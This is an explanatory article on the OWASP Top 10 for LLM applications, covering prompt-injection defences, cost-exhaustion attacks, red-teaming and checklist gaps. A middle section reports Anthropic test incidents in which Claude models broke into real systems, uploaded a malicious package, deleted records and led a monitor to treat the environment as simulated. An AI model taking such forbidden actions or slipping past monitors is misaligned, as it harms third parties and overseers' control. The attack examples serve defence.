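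The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can't show a security gain for GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the test, since attackers who adapt their methods have broken through every frontier model in large trials. CaMeL has an advantage over a filter against such attackers because its protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording. The experiments used no data policies, so they tested whether attackers could change the agents' actions, but not whether they could corrupt the data inside a legitimate action.

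These designs make agents less useful when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of their protected agents' task failures to plans that were fixed too early. An unprotected agent can add a step after seeing a result, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. The loss of usefulness was generally smaller for stronger models, perhaps because their plans cover more of the possible branches.

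AgentDojo probably understates how many tasks an agent fails when its design relies on an initial plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark do, and they also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. CaMeL and other such designs failed a large share of these tasks. A design that failed every task requiring a new plan and completed all the others would fail about 6% of AgentDojo's tasks and all of AgentDyn's. A team choosing a design that relies on an initial plan therefore needs to know how often its users' tasks require a new one.

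Rules on individual tools do not require a fixed plan, but they are hard to write for a large set of tools. One such system, Progent, reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). AgentDyn has about 33 tools per task on average, compared with 20 on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that Progent completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn because accurate access rules were difficult to set.

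### Limits on cost

An attacker can do damage by making the application do expensive work, without stealing data or changing anything. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry on Unbounded Consumption emphasises the difference between what a request costs the attacker, often almost nothing, and what it costs the company. Model providers commonly charge by the token, so limiting the number of requests does not limit the bill. Mozilla.ai's *Who Cares About LLM costs?* points out that a long document or a loop of retries can multiply the cost of a request without any change to the code.

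Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (all figures here are invented). An ordinary question with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.009. A request with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.60, about 67 times as much. If the application allows each user 100 requests an hour, an attacker sending only the larger requests from one account can cost the operator $1,440 a day.

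Agents can cost more still, because each step usually sends the model everything from the earlier steps again. If a run starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 5,000, the total input over *n* calls is:

input tokens = 10,000*n* + 2,500*n*(*n* − 1)

An agent run of ten calls uses 325,000 input tokens and costs $0.65. A run of a hundred calls uses 25,750,000 and costs $51.50, about 79 times as much. Microsoft notes that most cost-control products track only single requests, whereas an agent's run includes many. The bill also arrives too late to stop a run, so the application has to track usage while the agent is working.

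The 2026 edition recommends controls that count tokens, caps on spending, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when something looks wrong. A budget for the invented application might look like this:

| Limit | Value | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | 60,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, or $0.14 at most | The application rejects longer input and cuts off longer output |
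| One agent run | $1 | The run stops |
| One user | $10 a day | The user can't start new runs until the next day |
| Whole application | $1,000 a day | All model calls stop and the team receives an alert |

The token limits alone reduce the most an attacker can spend in a day from $1,440 to $336, and the user cap reduces it to $10. The application has to reserve the money before each call. Otherwise, a user with $1 left could start 50 calls at once, and each would pass the check before the cost of any call was recorded. Together they could spend $7. If the application first reserves $0.14 per call, only seven can start.

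With 100 accounts, the attacker can still use up the $1,000 limit for the whole application. The company's loss is limited, but the service stops for everyone, which may be what the attacker wanted. A circuit breaker can act earlier and more narrowly, for example by pausing any agent that repeats the same failed tool call five times. These limits will also affect some honest users, such as a lawyer whose contract is longer than 60,000 tokens. None of these controls helps if someone steals the application's key and calls the provider directly, so the company also needs a spending cap on its provider account.

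### When the boundary is misconfigured

These limits work only if someone has set them up correctly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems because a boundary was missing. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional target machine. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

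Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also faults the models, which disregarded evidence that their targets were real and took reckless steps to complete the exercise. These were hacking tests run without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way. They do show that telling a model it has no internet access does not prevent access. A correctly configured boundary can also allow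 too much. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

The logs did not limit the damage in time. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. When it later tested its monitoring on the incidents, new monitors that block actions caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

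A team can check a network boundary without relying on a model's account of it. Before each run, a short script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. A team can check permissions the same way. For example, the developer of the mailbox assistant can try to send an email with the assistant's read-only login and confirm that the server refuses.

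## How organisations use the list and what a checklist misses

Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* starts from OWASP's description of prompt injection and applies it to Android apps. It recommends that an app with permission to read the user's contacts give the model a tool that finds a single contact by name, rather than the whole address book. If the model suggests sending a message or making a call, the app should ask the user to confirm. OWASP writes for every kind of LLM application, so details like these have to come from someone who knows the platform.

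Security teams also use the list in threat modelling, which means drawing a system and working out where an attacker could interfere with it. Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk* describes a risk model and reference architecture that DryRun Security built around the list, with a diagram marking where the ten risks could appear in an application. James Wickett, DryRun's chief executive, says the hardest part is getting teams to stop thinking of the model as the brain and treat it as untrusted computing.

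Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also describes the list as a coverage checklist for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. To test an entry, they need an attack with an observable result. *Five OWASP AI Lists, One Practitioner Problem* (2026), an unsigned blog post, suggests goals such as making an agent email an outside address or delete a database record. For the mailbox assistant, a tester could send a message with hidden instructions and check the mail server for outgoing mail.

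Scanners such as NVIDIA's garak send hostile prompts automatically. The public incident dataset labels garak's tests with OWASP's 2025 numbers, so a team can relate them to the list. A scanner that only sends prompts can't detect whether a tool's login has more rights than it needs.

Buyers can use the entries to ask a supplier what it tested and which attacks succeeded. OWASP also publishes criteria for choosing a red-teaming company, according to *OWASP GenAI Security*, an unofficial index of its documents. Yet *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 86% of organisations in one survey deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing.

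Companies that already follow other frameworks often map the list to them. Two common ones are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from the research organisation MITRE. According to *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a chapter in a personal guide, OWASP covers what can go wrong, ATLAS covers how attackers do it, and NIST covers how an organisation manages the risk. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

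Mapping one framework to another can save a company from collecting the same evidence for several audits. The research firm Forrester found that 15 of the 39 controls in its framework for agents map to all five frameworks it compared, including the OWASP list. But a mapping only shows that two documents cover the same subject, so an auditor still has to check that each control works.

### Testing a model instead of an application

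In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote 100 hostile prompts, ten for each entry in the 2025 edition, and used them to test ten versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Five were general-purpose models and five were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers asked each model whether each prompt was safe, limited the answer to ten tokens and counted the prompt as detected if the answer contained the word "unsafe".

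Llama-Guard-3-1B, the smallest Guard model, did best, detecting 76 prompts. The version with eight billion parameters detected 33. Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.2-1B detected 73 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected 54, while two base models without instruction training detected none. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small, specialised models often outperform larger general-purpose ones on security tasks.

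The results only weakly support that conclusion because every prompt was hostile. A program that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. Without harmless prompts, there is no way to tell whether the small Guard model is better at recognising attacks or just calls more things unsafe. The two zeros are also hard to interpret, because a base model continues text instead of answering questions and may fail to produce the word "unsafe" for reasons unrelated to security.

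Each entry's score is based on only ten prompts. If a model catches seven of them and the prompts are a random sample of such attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 40% to 89%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged all ten injection prompts, and Shahin and Alsmadi call it highly resilient to direct prompt injection. They measured whether the model recognises an attack when asked about it. In an application, the attack would arrive while the model was summarising an email or answering a customer, and the model might follow the same text it would have flagged in the test.

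The experiment left out most of what makes an application safe or unsafe. The models had no tools to misuse and no document collection for an attacker to poison. A prompt about loading an unverified model can't test whether a company checks the files it downloads. A perfect score would therefore be little evidence of an application's safety. A poor score need not be a disaster either, because if the mailbox assistant's login is read-only, the mail server won't send a message however badly the model scores. A benchmark like this could still help a team choose an input filter if harmless prompts were added.

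### Downloads and working controls

According to OWASP, the 2026 edition passed 10,000 downloads in 48 hours, and the project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures indicate wide interest but don't measure how many people have changed a permission or added a spending cap.

*Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it between August and December 2025. Of that group, 24% had cyber security practices in place to manage the risks, which is about 7% of all businesses (0.31 × 0.24). Firms that are only considering AI have less reason to have such practices, so the share among actual users may be higher than 24%.

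The security vendor Pynt reports a much more favourable figure, with 54% of its 250 respondents saying their LLM security was fully deployed. The two surveys cover very different groups, since 98% of Pynt's organisations were adopting LLMs, and respondents may interpret "fully deployed" differently. Answers can also depend on the respondent's role. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing security flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

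Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a customer's systems. Its testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM systems as high risk, compared with 12% across all systems. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk LLM problems, the lowest share for any type of application. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low share largely to faults in the models, which customers often can't repair. Customers can still restrict the data and tools that a faulty model can reach.

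Cobalt's customers chose to pay for testing, so they may not be typical. None of these figures is specific to the OWASP list. To measure how many organisations follow the list's advice, someone would have to inspect their controls directly, for example by checking what each tool's login is allowed to do.

### Ten controls and an open path

A team can have a control for every entry on the list and still be vulnerable to an attack. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers in a chat window. Every night, a separate job uses the same model to read new support tickets, look up orders and email each customer an update. The job's login can read every order.

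An attacker files a ticket with hidden instructions to include other customers' orders in the reply. The table lists the shop's controls, using the 2026 numbers.

| Entry | The shop's control | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | A filter on chat messages | None, because the ticket doesn't pass through the chat |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | A scan of chat replies for personal data | None, because the job replies by email |
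| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Staff approval for refunds | None, because the attacker doesn't ask for a refund |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A hash check on the model | None, because the model is genuine |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Only editors can change help articles | None, because the instructions are in a ticket |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | A daily spending cap | None, because the attack costs very little |
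| LLM07 Misinformation | Links to sources in chat answers | None, because the stolen data is accurate |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | No passwords in the system prompt | None, because the job already has a login |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Access rules on document search | None, because the job queries the order database directly |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | HTML encoding in chat and email | None, because the orders are plain text |

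The shop scores ten out of ten on the checklist but still sends its customers' orders to the attacker. It could prevent this by letting the job look up only the orders of the customer who filed the ticket. That fix wouldn't change the score, because Excessive Agency is already ticked.

Matching controls to entries on the list can overstate how much protection they provide. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (Fasha, Sowan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system of agents that check what goes into a company's model and what comes out. It assigns input validation to three entries and output validation to four, so two components appear to deal with seven of the ten risks. But one of the seven is supply chain vulnerabilities, and a filter on users' messages won't find a backdoor in a downloaded model.

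*Five OWASP AI Lists* recommends starting with the system and tracing where sensitive data and untrusted text enter, where they mix, and what the system can do with the result. A quick version is to check for what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The nightly job has all three. The blog post warns against treating a system with only two of these properties as safe, because an injected instruction may still expose data to people inside the company.

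### Overlapping entries

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Rich Harang (2025), who contributed to the previous version, objects to how the new edition categorises risks. He thinks Vector and Embedding Weaknesses could be split between prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. He also finds data poisoning hard to distinguish from supply chain risks.

Some of the advice doesn't fit the risk it accompanies. The entry on sensitive information suggests homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Harang points out that this protects against an untrustworthy company running the model, but not against a user who can send prompts and read the replies. The poisoning entry recommends tracking versions of the training data but leaves out what Harang considers the most important protection, controlling who can change the data.

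The list also mixes causes, such as prompt injection, with consequences, such as disclosure. The 2026 edition's ring diagram largely resolves this by showing each entry's role in an attack. Overlap between entries does little harm to readers learning what can go wrong, and Harang calls the list's existence a net good. The overlap causes more trouble when a manager assigns each entry to a different team, because two teams may fix the same fault or each may leave it to the other.

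### A starting point without a pass mark

The list names risks without saying how much protection is enough. OWASP acknowledges the same limit in its older Top 10 for web applications, which it calls "primarily an awareness document" and, for anyone using it as a standard, "the bare minimum". Some of the risks are hard to test. For instance, a scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs but may not be able to tell whether existing logs record the breaches that matter. For testing, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, because its requirements are designed to be testable.

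Andrew van der Stock of OWASP told Pivot Point Security (2020) that the web list shows beginners "the places you're most likely to get mugged in". The same reasoning applies to the LLM list, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* states that neither the LLM list nor the agentic AI list is a compliance framework. The criticism is therefore fair when aimed at people who use the list as a certificate, but less fair when aimed at OWASP.

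OWASP discourages vendors from claiming full coverage of the web Top 10 "because it's simply untrue". Microsoft (2026) nevertheless presents its Agent Governance Toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's agentic list. The toolkit usefully enforces policies on an agent's actions while it runs. But "address" can mean anything from slightly reducing a risk to removing it, so a buyer also needs to know which attacks still work.

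A list of ten risks may also encourage teams to consider only those ten. *Five OWASP AI Lists* criticises teams for memorising that prompt injection comes first and treating the rest as boxes to tick. It describes attacks that fit the entries badly, such as one that shifts a model's behaviour over hundreds of turns without any single message looking hostile. But the post also acknowledges that OWASP's most comprehensive guide rarely comes up when developers plan their work. A shorter list is more likely to be read, although the 2026 edition is still a long document.

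### What the list leaves out

Haller (2024), in *Securing AI*, argues that criminals usually want quick money. They can often get it more easily by stealing training data from badly configured storage, or by using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, than by manipulating a model. Haller gives the example of ShadowRay, a flaw in an AI framework that let attackers submit tasks without logging in. Haller considers the list good for raising awareness but thinks companies should secure their AI tools and ordinary infrastructure first.

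*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) offers some support for this. The study covers 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers matched 100 of them by hand to OWASP's 2025 entries. The LLM risks consistently arose from conventional coding weaknesses. However, advisories mostly report flaws in code, so they would probably show this pattern even if other kinds of failure were common.

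OWASP has mostly responded to complaints about scope by publishing other documents. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. OWASP's *AI Exchange* has 384 pages of guidance and also covers AI that does not process language. For example, it includes evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it. Teams can look up attackers' methods in ATLAS.

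These documents answer the objection about scope but give teams more to read. *Five OWASP AI Lists* opens with a meeting where nobody could say which of five OWASP documents to use for a security review. The crosswalk, published five months later, helps a team find related entries and controls, but the team still has to decide which ones matter for its own system.

### Sponsors and the Agent Control Standard

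Security companies pay to support the project and sell products for the risks it ranks. OWASP's September 2026 announcement named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors and included praise from several security vendors. Akamai's commentary on the new edition discusses the rise of Excessive Agency and Hidden Context Exposure, then describes the benefits of its own AI firewall.

A similar concern applies to the Agent Control Standard, which also joined the project in September. According to Forkast, Zenity originally developed it. In OWASP's announcement, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury praised the high ranking of Excessive Agency, the risk that the standard most directly addresses.

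OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes how agent platforms can provide hooks, or points where other software can apply a policy while the agent runs. A company could write a rule once and use it on several platforms. If the shop's chat assistant and nightly job both ran on such platforms, one rule could restrict order lookups in both, but it would not apply to a job that bypasses the hooks. The standard is still at an early stage, and Pillar Security, a founding contributor, describes version 0.1.0. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, so a buyer should check which one a product supports.

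The vendors' work is open to inspection, which is the best reply to the worry about them. The standard has an open-source licence, and according to its launch announcement on Business Wire, no single company owns or controls it. Much of the list's advice also requires no new product. Constantin calls Wilson's recommendations "unglamorous", and they begin with read-only tools.

Under an open licence, the company that writes the first draft can still choose which problem to solve. The sponsorship isn't evidence that anyone changed the ranking, though. Comparing the votes of security vendors' employees with everyone else's would test this more directly.

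### Old editions in new documents

*Five OWASP AI Lists*, published in April 2026, uses the 2023 numbering, in which LLM06 is sensitive information disclosure, although it mentions the 2025 edition elsewhere. Haller's article came out eight days after the 2025 edition and still discusses the 2023 risks. Cyber Security News uses the 2026 edition but swaps two entries, putting Unbounded Consumption tenth instead of sixth and output handling sixth instead of tenth.

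These mistakes matter most when a contract or test report gives only an entry's number. A supplier that says it passed LLM06 could be referring to any of three risks, depending on the edition. Buyers can avoid the problem by asking for the edition and the full name of each entry.

Results based on the 2025 edition are still useful because all ten of its categories remain in some form. But a test plan from that year may need new cases, such as instructions hidden in audio or video, which a team will miss if it only renumbers its old results.
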